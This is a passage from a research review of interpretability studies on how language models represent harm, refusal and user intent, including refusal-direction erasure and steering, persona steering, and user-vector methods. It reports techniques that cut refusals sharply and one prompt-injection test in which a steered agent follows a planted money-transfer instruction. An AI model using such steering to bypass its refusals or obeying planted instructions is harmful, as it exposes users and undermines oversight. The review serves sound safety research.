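A model's belief that something is harmful would normally affect what the model says when asked and what it does, and it would persist when the wording changes. Reply inversion supports the connection with what the model says. Harmfulness steering causes refusals, but only in Llama-3 did it do so about as reliably as refusal steering, and overlap between the two directions may partly explain this. The evidence for stability under rewording is the weakest, given Latent Guard's results on unfamiliar texts and Wang and colleagues' findings on similar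 probes.

Some manipulated prompts lower the refusal signal but leave the harm signal in place. Zhao and colleagues take this to mean that the model still recognises the danger. The harm signal could also remain because the request still contains dangerous words and topics, which the hidden state at the instruction would encode whether or not the model judged the request harmful. The same ambiguity affects their finding that the harmfulness score barely moved after they fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests. For some persuasive prompts, the harmfulness score itself turned negative, so the model's supposed belief that a request is harmful can fail along with its refusal.

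A model's representation of "harmful" is not necessarily a moral judgement. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* compared the harmfulness direction in GPT-OSS with a set of directions for moral foundations, a classification of moral concerns from psychology. The share of the harmfulness direction within that set was 0.18, compared with about 0.04 expected by chance. Although this overlap exceeds chance, most of the direction lay outside the moral concerns that the researchers measured.

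For these reasons, it is safer to say that a model registers a request as harmful than that it believes the request is harmful. Registering here means that the hidden state differs between harmful and harmless requests in a way that can influence the model's judgement of harm, as it did in reply inversion. A crime novelist's request for a murder scene might register as harmful in this sense because it resembles requests that the model refuses. The model could then accept the request without any conflict between what it registered and what it did.

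## What pretraining supplies and what safety training adds

A language model could start to represent harm during pretraining, which produces a base model that only predicts text, or during post-training, which turns the base model into an assistant. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example replies. It continues with training on preferences between replies and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good replies. People write a great deal about theft, cruelty and poison, so representing harm should help a base model predict their text, while representing "decline this request" should help less.

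Whether a representation comes from pretraining or safety training affects how likely other models are to have it. Another model trained on similar text would probably acquire a representation that comes from pretraining, while one that comes from safety training depends on what that training contained.

### Moral content in the OLMo-3 checkpoints

The most detailed evidence comes from OLMo-3-7B, because its developer, Ai2, released checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at many points in its training. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, a preprint by Reblitz-Richardson, compares 25 of them. At each checkpoint, it computes the difference in means between morally loaded and neutral texts. In a typical pair, a driver either stops to help a fallen cyclist or merely slows down for one. Three collections of such texts give three directions, and the moral subspace is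 their span.

At step 1000, early in pretraining, the moral directions already had a cosine similarity of 0.869 with those in the fully pretrained model. The similarity rose to 0.999 by the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning then lowered it to 0.757, an angle of about 40 degrees, and it stayed between 0.757 and 0.759 through preference training and reinforcement learning.

Reblitz-Richardson concludes that post-training rotated the moral subspace once, after which it stayed fixed. This is probably right, because the cosine with the base model's directions stayed constant, and a further rotation of 20 degrees in a random direction would have lowered it from 0.757 to about 0.71. However, a constant cosine doesn't prove that the directions stopped moving, because they could rotate around the base model's directions at a fixed angle of 40 degrees.

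A linear probe for moral content was 100 percent accurate at every checkpoint, so its accuracy shows little about how the representation developed. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the finding to seven base models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. Each distinguished text about five kinds of moral concern from other text, though only by the low standard of an AUC above 0.55, where guessing gives 0.5. Post-training strengthened or weakened these distinctions differently in each family but did not introduce them.

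### A weak precursor of the refusal direction

Refusal in OLMo-3 developed differently. Reblitz-Richardson computed a refusal direction in the finished assistant at the last token before the reply, then repeated the calculation in the base model to look for a precursor. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.155.

That value is higher than expected by chance. The preprint compares it with random directions that vary in the same way as real hidden states, 95 percent of which had a cosine below 0.070. Noise doesn't explain why the value is low, since separate halves of the prompts gave almost the same direction in each model. The two directions also didn't converge late in pretraining. Over the last 13 checkpoints, the precursor's cosine with its final form rose from 0.93 to 1.0, while its cosine with the eventual refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155.

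The preprint overstates the difference when it contrasts 0.155 with the 0.999 for moral content, because the 0.999 comes from comparing two points within pretraining. The corresponding figure across post-training is 0.757. The gap between 0.155 and 0.757 is still large, but some of it may come from where the researcher read the hidden states. The moral directions are averages over the words of a text, while the refusal direction comes from a formatting token of the chat template. A base model has little reason to learn what that token means, so its hidden state there could change a lot in post-training for reasons unrelated to refusal. A control direction at the same token, such as one for whether the request is in French, would show how much of the change is specific to refusal.

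"Precursor" may also be the wrong word for the base model's direction. The subtraction that produces it compares harmful requests with harmless ones, whether or not the model would refuse them, so the direction may simply represent harmfulness. The low cosine would then be another instance of harmfulness and refusal having different directions, and would be little evidence of whether the base model represents refusal elsewhere.

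### Base models that refuse

Some base models refuse harmful requests. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the base version of Llama-3.1-8B began 21 percent of its replies to harmful requests with a phrase such as "I can't". One possible reason is that web text collected since chatbots became popular includes their refusals.

Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction in this base model, in a version with only supervised fine-tuning, and in the finished Instruct model. They then tested whether directions from an earlier stage still worked at a later one. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model refused. Without any intervention, the base, fine-tuned and Instruct models refused 21, 99 and 98 percent of harmful requests, respectively, and at most 1 percent of harmless ones.

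| Model tested | Source of direction | Harmful requests refused after erasure | Harmless requests refused after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 17 | 59 |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | 79 | 100 |
| Fine-tuned | Base | 99 | 85 |
| Instruct | Instruct | 1 | 100 |
| Instruct | Fine-tuned | 36 | 98 |
| Instruct | Base | 95 | 8 |

Erasing the base model's direction had almost no effect on the later models. This is closely related to the direction's very low cosine with theirs, because erasure works poorly when the cosine is low. If the cosine in Llama were 0.155, as in OLMo-3, erasure would remove only 2.4 percent of the relevant component. Steering is less affected by a low cosine, which may be why the base model's direction could still make the fine-tuned model refuse 85 percent of harmless requests.

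Erasing the base model's own direction reduced that model's refusals only from 21 to 17 percent, so the direction explains little of why the base model refuses. Du and colleagues also chose the most effective layer and token separately for each model, so some of the difference between the directions could come from comparing different layers and tokens.

Post-training changed the direction separating true statements from false ones less, and this direction was very similar in all three Llama models. On six sets of statements, a truth probe from the base model came within 3.8 percentage points of the Instruct model's own probe when both were applied to the Instruct model. Steering the later models with the base model's truth direction was about as effective as steering them with their own.

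Refusal directions transfer better from chat models to base models than the reverse. Du and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which directions from chat models worked in their base models. If adding such a direction makes a base model decline, the base model must already be able to turn the resulting hidden state into a refusal. Safety training may then mostly add the connection from harmful requests to this state. A less interesting explanation is that the direction raises the probability of words such as "sorry", and any model of human text can continue an apology.

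*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) offers evidence about when the usual refusal direction appears, using another series of OLMo checkpoints. The base model refused little, and erasing the direction had a negligible effect. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all the test requests, and erasing the direction reduced its refusals. Erasure had a larger effect after the later training stages, though the direction changed little. Because the stages used different data as well as different methods, the series doesn't show that imitation training itself creates the direction.

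### Old features and new ones

A new direction can be a new combination of things that the base model already represented. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that features learned from the base version of Gemma could reconstruct the chat model's refusal direction with a cosine of 0.86, compared with 0.98 for features trained on chat data. Even apart from the difference in models, this is compatible with the 0.155 in OLMo-3, because an autoencoder can combine many features, while the 0.155 compares the assistant's refusal direction with a single direction in the base model. However, the 0.86 is weak evidence of inheritance from the base model, because a large set of features can approximate many vectors that the base model never produces.

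Some features appear to be new in the chat model. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on a base model and its chat version together, which lets researchers check which features belong to only one of them. Using one, *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found several chat-only features related to refusal. One responded to requests for harmful instructions and another to harmful content in the user's message. Safety training therefore seems to add some of the representation of harmfulness as well as refusal. For example, a base model might represent that a text is about poison, but learn to represent that a user is asking for poison only in post-training.

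### Harmfulness before safety training

The OLMo-3 series tracks moral content, so it doesn't directly show where the representation of harmfulness comes from. Most of the harmfulness direction in GPT-OSS lay outside the moral subspace, and the overlap in OLMo-3 was larger (0.46) but still partial. A stable moral subspace therefore doesn't imply that the harmfulness direction was present or stable. The refusal precursor is the closest measure of harmfulness in the series, because it compares harmful requests with harmless ones. It was consistent across the last checkpoints of pretraining.

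More direct evidence comes from probes on base models. In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024), simple classifiers distinguished malicious from normal inputs with more than 95 percent accuracy after the first few layers, and their accuracy was about the same whether or not the model had safety training. The paper concludes that models learn ethical concepts in pretraining. But classifiers that responded to vocabulary would probably also succeed this early in the network.

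A harder test uses harmful and harmless requests that share the same alarming words. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, did this with the 450 prompts of XSTest. Each probe read a base model's hidden states, averaged over the last eight tokens of the prompt, and was tested on types of prompt left out of its training data. A second test, on another collection called OR-Bench, measured how well the probes ranked toxic requests above harmless ones that sound dangerous. The table gives AUC for both tests and the share of these harmless OR-Bench requests that each probe flagged as unsafe.

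| Base model | XSTest | OR-Bench | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |
| Best classifier using only the text | 0.728 | 0.640 | – |

On XSTest, every probe clearly outperformed the text classifier, so the base models' hidden states contained information about harm beyond the presence of alarming words. This is the best evidence here that pretraining supplies a representation of harmfulness. The advantage was much smaller on OR-Bench, especially for Llama, where it was only 0.03. The probes flagged at most 3 percent of ordinary instructions but about a third of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, so part of what they detect is the appearance of harm.

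Developers can also filter pretraining data for safety or mix in examples of instructions and replies, so a base model may already have been trained on some assistant-like material. Tsatsos's results therefore show what was present before the official post-training, rather than what ordinary web text alone would produce.

### Whether a base-model probe still works

Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to the developer's chat model built from the same base model. The AUC on XSTest changed by between −0.006 and +0.027. The probes also worked on distilled models, which DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the same base models on 800,000 examples curated with its reasoning model R1. For these models, the AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.010. The intervals don't rule out a small loss, but there is no sign that the probes failed.

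They continued to work even though the direction between safe and unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 34 degrees in the chat models and 30 to 35 degrees in the distilled ones. To see how much damage a rotation should do, Tsatsos converted each AUC into a distance between the two classes, in units of their spread:

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If the safe and unsafe prompts formed two equal round clouds, and the only change were a rotation by an angle $\theta$, the old probe would keep a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the distance that a newly trained probe could find. This predicts 82 to 86 percent for the distilled models, but the old probes kept 88 to 98 percent.

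A likely reason is that a probe responds only to the component of the hidden state along its own direction. If a model shifts the average for unsafe prompts partly along another direction in which individual prompts hardly vary, the angle grows but the probe's ranking barely changes. The rotation also wasn't specific to safety. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and they rotated by similar amounts under distillation. The 40-degree rotation of the moral-content direction in OLMo-3 may not be specific to morality either.

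These results concern decoding only, because Tsatsos didn't steer the models or record their replies. The chat models also ran without their chat template.

### Tracing what refusal depends on

Reblitz-Richardson used interchange patching to test whether refusal in the finished OLMo-3 model depends on the inherited moral content. The researcher runs the model on two matched requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's funds and one for help managing them honestly, then runs it on one request again while replacing some of its internal values with the corresponding values from the other run. If the replacement changes the score along the refusal direction at the last token before the reply, the replaced values contained something that refusal depends on.

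The replacement can be partial:

$$x' = x + P_k\,(x_{\text{twin}} - x)$$

Here $x$ stands for the internal values, and $P_k$ keeps only the part of the difference that lies within the first $k$ moral directions. The result is a transfer score, the share of the full effect that the partial replacement reproduces:

$$R(k) = \frac{\text{effect of replacing } k \text{ directions}}{\text{effect of replacing everything}}$$

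In the original 23 pairs, a full replacement changed the refusal score by −0.0833. Replacing only the component along the harmfulness direction changed it by −0.0261, a transfer of 0.31 of the full effect. Using three random directions instead changed it by −0.0005.

Reblitz-Richardson then increased $k$ from 1 to 16, using 42 pairs for refusal, and also measured the effect on a judgment direction for comparison. The judgment direction separates the model's approving answers to moral questions from its disapproving ones.

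| Moral directions replaced | Refusal transfer (95% interval) | Judgment transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.07) | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 (0.14 to 0.48) | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 (0.11 to 0.40) | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 (0.13 to 0.41) | 0.66 |

Adding more moral directions kept increasing the effect on judgment but not the effect on refusal. The harmfulness direction alone had a refusal transfer of 0.33, at least as high as that of all 16 moral directions together. The preprint concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a narrow signal of harm rather than on the broad moral content that the model uses for judgment.

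The negative half of this conclusion is better supported than the positive half. About 76 percent of the effect on refusal lay outside the 16 moral directions, but about two thirds also lay outside the harmfulness direction, so most of what moved the refusal score in these pairs is still unidentified. It could be harmfulness that a single direction fails to capture, or another difference between the requests.

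The contrast with judgment is also statistically uncertain. The preprint gives no interval for the gap at each value of $k$. In a related comparison, patches restricted to the original three-direction moral subspace transferred 0.21 more to judgment than to refusal, but the interval (−0.07 to 0.39) includes zero. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that about 140 pairs would settle the question. The judgment figures also seem to come from a separate set of pairs, since they stayed the same when the number of refusal pairs grew from 23 to 42.

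OLMo-3 is also an awkward model for studying refusal because it refuses few harmful requests. On a five-level scale of harmful intent, it refused about 0, 17, 0, 17 and 17 percent of requests, from least to most severe, which suggests that each level had very few requests. It refused more often on other collections, up to 62 percent. The patching experiment, however, measured scores along a direction rather than refusals. If those scores are only weakly related to the model's replies, the experiment is weaker evidence about behaviour.

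In the same preprint, Reblitz-Richardson erased the judgment direction at one layer, and OLMo-3's refusals of 100 harmful requests rose from 62 to 74. Erasing each of five random directions changed no refusals. Moral judgment may influence refusal somewhat after all, or the judgment direction may overlap with something close to refusal. The separation between judgment and refusal also does not hold in every model, since in Llama-3.1-8B the moral content affected refusal about as much as it affected judgment.

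### What goes into pretraining

Developers can also change what pretraining supplies. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) compared an ordinary base model with one whose pretraining was designed for safety. When given the beginning of an unsafe text, the ordinary model completed it unsafely 44 percent of the time, and the safety-pretrained model did so 11 percent of the time. After instruction tuning, the two models scored almost the same on standard safety tests, so these tests can miss a difference that began in pretraining.

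That difference can reappear later in training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared models that had received either web text or safety-related text in the last stretch of pretraining. It matched them after supervised fine-tuning, then trained them on human preferences between chatbot replies. The refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 9.1 percentage points in the models given web text and by 6.8 in those given safety text. The 2.3-point gap was consistent over three repetitions but small, and the models ended up close together when the preference training used a gentler setting. The refusal rates don't show which representation the safety text affected.

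*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) trained models on matched safety data in three ways: by imitating replies, by imitating replies that begin with explicit reasoning about safety, and by learning from preferences. According to Tsatsos, the study found that the post-training method also affects how a model computes refusal, and that some methods produce a distinct mechanism. Two assistants made from the same base model could therefore refuse the same requests through different internal mechanisms.

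## How the model's view of its user affects refusal

Whether a chat model refuses can depend on both the request and how the model represents the user, for example as selfish or well-meaning. To study the effect of the user representation, researchers keep the request the same and change the information about the user in either the prompt or the model's hidden states.

### Personas and disclosure

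In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) ran an early test on Llama-2-Chat-13B, the model from the dashboard study. The models they studied refused all of the original harmful requests, so they had another language model reword the requests to make the harm less obvious. Llama answered 39 percent of 100 reworded requests, counting any sign of willingness to help as an answer. They then varied the user's persona. Four personas were prosocial (curious, altruistic, law-abiding and power-avoidant), four were their opposites, and a preference for coffee over tea served as a control.

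Most antisocial personas made the model answer less often when the prompt stated them. "Curious" was the only stated persona that made it answer significantly more often. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspect the model discounts users who vouch for their own good character. About a tenth of the reworded requests had become harmless, and the persona statements tended to increase refusals of these too, so they seem to have made the model more likely to refuse in general.

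Steering had larger effects, mostly on the harmful requests. When the researchers steered the model's view of the user away from "selfish", it answered 52 percent of the requests. Steering directly away from refusal raised the response rate by less than a tenth of its original value. Ghandeharioun and colleagues conclude that changing the perceived user affects refusal more than targeting refusal does. This conclusion depends heavily on their refusal vector, which they computed from yes-or-no questions about whether the model considered it appropriate to respond. Arditi and colleagues computed their refusal direction from actual requests, and it had a much stronger effect on refusal in other Llama-2 models.

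To find out why personas mattered, the researchers copied hidden states from steered runs into a second prompt, which asked the model to describe the user's motives. The descriptions were more charitable when the runs had been steered away from the "selfish" persona. In one case, the model explained a request for misinformation as a wish to present a "fictional study" that would make readers think critically. The researchers infer that the persona changes how the model interprets the request. However, they took the hidden states from the same layer where they had added the persona vector, before later layers could process it. The charitable descriptions may therefore reflect the meaning of the added vector rather than a new interpretation of the request.

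The angle between a persona vector and the refusal vector also predicted the persona's effect. The cosine was 0.88 for "selfish", 0.76 for "power-seeking" and 0.74 for "unlawful", compared with an average of 0.59. Some of this similarity comes from the format, because all the vectors were differences between "Yes" and "No" answers, and vectors that favoured "Yes" resembled one another whatever they meant. It is unclear why steering away from "selfish" raised the response rate more than four times as much as steering away from refusal, when the two vectors were only 28 degrees apart. Either the vectors had different lengths, or the part of the "selfish" vector not shared with refusal caused most of the effect.

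### Belief Self-Distillation

Ghandeharioun and colleagues chose the personas and wrote the statements that defined them. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead used a four-step method that starts from what a model attributes to users in existing conversations.

The researchers begin by asking the model multiple-choice questions about the user after each conversation. One version of the question about the user's intent offers "good-faith" and "abusive" as options. Because models can favour an answer for its letter or position, the researchers repeat each question at least four times with varied wording and rotated options, then average the probabilities. They call the result, $b$, the model's belief about that attribute. Like the revealed beliefs of Choi and colleagues, it can be wrong about the actual user.

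A copy of the model, the teacher, then reads only the conversation. The researchers take its hidden state $h_T$ at the last token of one layer and compress it with a matrix $A$, the read map:

$$v = A\,h_T$$

This reduces 4,096 numbers to 128, which form the user vector $v$. Another copy, the student, receives a question about the user but not the conversation. A second matrix $B$, the write map, adds the user vector to the student's hidden state $h_S$:

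$$h_S' = h_S + B\,v$$

Finally, training adjusts $A$ and $B$ until the student's answer probabilities $\hat b$ match the belief $b$. The loss for one question is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$L = \sum_k b_k \ln \frac{b_k}{\hat b_k}$$

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to "benign" and 0.1 to "adversarial" after reading a conversation. A student with no information about the conversation assigns 0.5 to each and has a loss of 0.37. If the user vector changes the student's probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, the loss falls to 0.04. The model's parameters never change, so anything the student learns about the conversation has to pass through the 128 numbers.

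The teacher's hidden state comes from before any question about the user, unlike the one the dashboard's reading probes used. Even so, the user vector may contain only cues, such as the topic of the conversation, from which the student infers an attribute once the question appears.

Holmov and colleagues applied the method to 13 attributes in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B. Five are sociodemographic, such as gender and income, and the other eight concern the interaction, such as the user's intent, emotional state and trust in AI. The models' answers were most consistent for intent, where 92 to 95 percent of the differently worded questions produced the majority answer. The training texts were about 27,000 real conversations and 31,000 adversarial prompts, which the researchers added because suspicious or hostile users are rare in ordinary chats.

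### Reading and changing the user vector

The compressed vector kept most of the information that a linear probe could read. In Llama, probes on the user vector had an F1 score of 0.67, compared with 0.70 on the full hidden state and 0.32 on random vectors. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score, here averaged so that rare attribute values count as much as common ones.)

To steer the model, the researchers subtracted the mean user vector for one attribute value, such as male, from the mean for another, such as female, and added the difference through the write map. They compared this with adding ordinary differences in means from the raw hidden states, and with adding random vectors of the same size. The table gives the percentage of the model's multiple-choice answers that switched to the new value.

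| Model | User vector | Raw hidden state | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78 | 21 | 13 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51 | 38 | 27 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44 | 21 | 15 |

This comparison favours the user vector, because the write map was trained to produce exactly these answers, while the ordinary difference in means was not. For open-ended replies, Holmov and colleagues give only examples of changes, such as a different protagonist in a story.

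Steering one attribute in Llama also switched the answers about the other 12 attributes 37 percent of the time on average. That is nearly three times as often as a random vector switched the target attribute. The user vector may therefore encode broad types of user or conversation more than separate facts about a person.

### Stated cues and natural conversations

Holmov and colleagues then tested whether probes trained on stated user attributes work on conversations where the user doesn't state them. They placed cues such as "I don't have much money" before ordinary tasks and trained probes on the resulting hidden states. In Llama, these probes had an F1 score of 0.99 on new prompts of the same kind but only 0.43 on the natural conversations, where guessing would give 0.34. Probes trained on the elicited beliefs scored 0.70 on the natural conversations and 0.72 on the stated cues.

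The fall from 0.99 to 0.43 is a serious problem for studies that rely on stated cues, though both figures should be read with caution. Each attribute value had only four phrasings, which appeared in both training and testing, so a probe could reach 0.99 by recognising the sentences. The stated-cue probes were also trained on what the user had said, but the natural test scored them against the model's multiple-choice answers. More than half of the "natural" collection consisted of adversarial prompts, which are not typical conversations. The result shows that directions from stated cues poorly predict the model's answers about other users, but it is weaker evidence that the model represents stated and inferred attributes separately.

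### Changing the inferred intent

Four of the steering directions were nearly the same. They lead from adversarial to benign intent, from scepticism to trust in AI, from low to high tolerance for AI errors, and from a hostile to a conversational style. The average cosine similarity between them was 0.91, while random 128-dimensional vectors typically have cosine similarities within about 0.09 of zero. Holmov and colleagues propose that the models use this shared axis to classify users and adjust how cautiously they respond.

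They tested the idea in Llama, using the intent direction to represent all four. Across 390 prompts from a collection of forbidden questions, a prompt's position along that direction predicted whether the model would refuse, with an AUC of 0.94 and an accuracy of 88 percent. Steering the model's view of the user from adversarial towards benign lowered its refusal rate on a different set of harmful requests from 98 to 62 percent.

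Steering by gender reduced the rate to 87 percent, as did random directions on average. About 11 of the 36 points could therefore come from disturbing the hidden state in any direction, which leaves about 25 that depend on the specific direction. The effect is clear, although the random average comes from only three directions. It is also better evidence that the model uses its view of the user than the switched multiple-choice answers are, because training the two maps never involved refusal.

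### The user's intent or the harmfulness of the request

Holmov and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on the model's view of its user as well as on the request. The steering experiment supports this only if the axis represents the user. It could instead represent the harmfulness of the request, which also affects refusal. In the forbidden questions, the request is the only evidence of the user's intent, so a model that represents the request as dangerous would probably also represent the user as adversarial. The 0.94 would then be another case of harmfulness predicting refusal.

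The axis could even reflect whether the model is about to refuse. Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states at the last token before the reply cluster by whether the model will refuse. Holmov and colleagues read the hidden state at the last token of the input. If that token is part of the formatting that follows the user's instruction and opens the reply, its hidden state already contains much of the decision that the axis is supposed to explain.

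The mixture of training texts offers another explanation for the cosine of 0.91. Suppose that, within each of the two sources, the user vector did not depend on the attribute at all. Let $p$ be the share of users classed as adversarial whose texts come from the adversarial prompts, and $q$ the same share for users classed as benign. The difference between the two averages would be

$$\mu_{\text{adversarial}} - \mu_{\text{benign}} = (p - q)\,(\mu_{\text{prompts}} - \mu_{\text{chats}})$$

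where the last two averages are over the two sources. The same calculation applies to hostile and conversational users, or to sceptical and trusting ones, with other values of $p$ and $q$. All the directions would lie along the line between the sources, with a cosine of 1, even if the model had no common concept of a dangerous user. Some evidence counts against the simplest version of this explanation. A probe classes the average user vector as benign with a confidence of 0.98, even though more than half of the texts were adversarial prompts, so the boundary between adversarial and benign users probably isn't just the boundary between the sources. Computing the four directions separately within each source would settle how much the mixture contributes.

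The best way to separate intent from harmfulness is to test cases where they differ. For example, a man might say he wants to frighten his former wife and ask what time it gets dark, which is a harmless request despite his bad intent. A pharmacist might ask with good intent which painkillers are lethal in combination, which is a dangerous request. The man should score as adversarial and the pharmacist as benign if the axis tracks intent, but the pharmacist's request should score as the harmful one if it tracks harmfulness. Researchers could also steer the model along the axis and ask it both whether the user means harm and whether the request could cause harm. If both answers changed equally, there would be little reason to name the axis after the user.

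*TrustMI* (Lasnier, Froger et al., 2026) avoided part of this problem by keeping the request fixed when computing its directions. It used 2,000 conversations in which the user makes a claim that the model can't check, such as having a professional qualification. Each conversation has two possible replies that both complete the request, but only one relies on the claim. A direction that distinguishes these replies is unlikely to represent refusal or the harmfulness of the request. Steering along such directions made replies more or less trusting in six models from the Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. This worked even when the researchers changed only the hidden states of the user's message, before the model began its reply.

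Lasnier and colleagues then tested the directions on models acting as agents. In one case, Qwen3.5-27B read bank records that contained a planted instruction to transfer money. It ignored the instruction when steered towards distrust and followed it when steered towards trust. In these tests, the steering was applied while the model read tool outputs as well as the user's messages, so the result concerns trust in whatever the model reads, not just trust in the user.

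A model's answers about the user's intent can depend on its training as well as on how harmful the request is. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B on invented articles about people using AI for the same tasks but with different motives. The copy trained on articles that described most users as exploitative attributed bad intentions to 78 percent of benign requests, compared with at most 2 percent for the other copies. This training also raised the model's scores for manipulative and callous traits and lowered ratings of its alignment, so it may have changed the model's own character as well as its view of users.

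### The assistant's own role

A model that sees its user as trustworthy may also take on a more accommodating role, so some effects that researchers attribute to the model's view of the user could come from its representation of the assistant. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) studied that role in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Zhong and Li computed a "compliant persona" direction by comparing the models' hidden states when instructed to answer fully and when instructed to withhold information. They then added this direction while the models responded to 313 harmful requests.

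In Llama, the refusal rate fell from 97.4 to 1.6 percent, but 56.2 percent of all replies were neither refusals nor harmful, and were typically incoherent or off topic. The refusal rate alone would therefore greatly overstate how much harmful help the model gave. In Qwen, the refusal rate fell from 69.0 to 31.9 percent.

The compliant direction had a cosine of only −0.18 with the refusal direction in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. Zhong and Li conclude that it does not simply cancel refusal. But adding a vector along the compliant direction still moves Llama's hidden state away from refusal by 18 percent of the vector's length, so a large enough vector could cancel part of the refusal signal directly. The label "persona" is also doubtful, because the instructions to withhold information included explicit orders to refuse. The direction may represent the difference between answering and declining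 rather than a character that the model adopts.

Zhong and Li tested whether the persona was responsible by erasing the compliant direction after adding it. The table gives the results for Llama as percentages of all replies.

| Intervention | Refused | Harmful | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Add compliant direction | 1.6 | 42.2 | 56.2 |
| Add, then erase at the same layer | 96.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
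| Add, then erase two layers later | 85.9 | 10.2 | 3.8 |
| Add, then erase four layers later | 49.8 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Add, then erase a random direction two layers later | 1.6 | 44.4 | 54.0 |

The recovery to 96.8 percent is the largest but the least informative, because erasing a vector at the layer where it was just added undoes the intervention. It mainly shows that the model still refuses without its usual component along the compliant direction. The recovery to 85.9 percent is more informative, because removing the vector restored most refusals even after it had affected the computation in two layers. Erasing the direction two layers before adding the vector had almost no effect, as expected, since there was nothing to remove yet.

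Zhong and Li conclude that the model computes refusal as usual and the compliant persona then blocks its expression in late layers. They base this partly on an experiment that added both the compliant direction and the refusal direction. In Llama, adding the refusal direction at an earlier layer than the compliant direction left the refusal rate at 2.6 percent, while adding it at a later layer raised the rate to between 42.8 and 65.5 percent. The early result is hard to interpret because the judges disagreed about the replies. One classed 98.1 percent of them as unsafe, while two others found almost no harmful information in them. The experiments show that a direction describing the assistant can influence refusal, but they give weaker support for the claim that the persona blocks refusal in late layers.

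Holmov and colleagues compared the intent direction with gender and random directions, but not with a direction for the assistant's compliance. If steering towards a benign user also moved the hidden state towards a compliant assistant, that shift, rather than the model's view of the user, could have reduced refusals.

### Named users and stated purposes in current models

In ordinary use, a model often receives real information about its user. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, includes the account holder's e-mail address in the text that the model reads. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 borderline requests under each of 280 user identities. The identities were 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities and 70 invented members of the public. Without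 knowing the user's identity, a judge recorded whether Claude refused, how much it helped, and whether it questioned the user's motives.

Famous AI figures received about as many outright refusals as the general public, but the judge's ratings of suspicion and substantive help varied more from person to person. The judge rated Claude's responses to Amanda Askell, who leads its character training, as suspicious 7.3 percentage points less often than average and as substantively helpful 8.1 points more often. It rated responses to the linguist Emily Bender as suspicious 14 points more often than average and as substantively helpful 13 points less often. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues stress that these differences describe how the model responds to a name and are not evidence about the people.

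With 280 identities, chance will produce some large differences. The researchers estimate that noise alone would give average suspicion over 100 requests a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. A shift of 14 points is five times that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. After correcting for noise, they estimate a spread of 3.4 to 3.7 points among famous AI figures and 1.0 among ordinary users, which suggests that Claude does respond to particular people. The effects don't fully replicate in other models. GLM-5.2 also showed little change in refusals on average, but it showed no significant differences in suspicion between individuals.

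Across all the tasks in the main study, a second judge found that Claude's written reasoning mentioned the user's identity in only 0.84 percent of the trials it examined. Someone who read only Claude's reasoning would therefore miss most of the effect, which makes a reliable measurement of the user representation more valuable. However, the study measured only behaviour, and a name could change Claude's replies without Claude judging the user's intent. For example, "Amanda Askell" might bring up AI safety as a topic and so make a borderline request look like research.

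Users can also say who they are or why they are asking. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark of computer-security requests that could serve attackers or defenders, added claims that the user was a student, worked on a security team, was testing a client's systems or was building a benchmark. On 50 tasks, these claims had little effect on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and a DeepSeek model. They had a larger effect on GPT-5.6 Terra, which comes from the same developer as GPT-6.1 Sol. Terra's rate of correct refusals fell from 54.5 percent to between 20.8 and 50.6 percent, depending on the claim.

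## What fine-tuning changes and what it leaves in place

Companies often train a finished assistant further, for example to write code or answer medical questions. This fine-tuning can make the assistant refuse fewer harmful requests, even when nothing in the new examples is harmful. Studies of the model's internals seem to contradict one another. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on examples of harmful compliance, the harmfulness score barely changed. But Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, found that ordinary instruction tuning moved the refusal direction in all three models they studied. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, found that harmful fine-tuning rotated the harmfulness direction by an average of 54.4 degrees.

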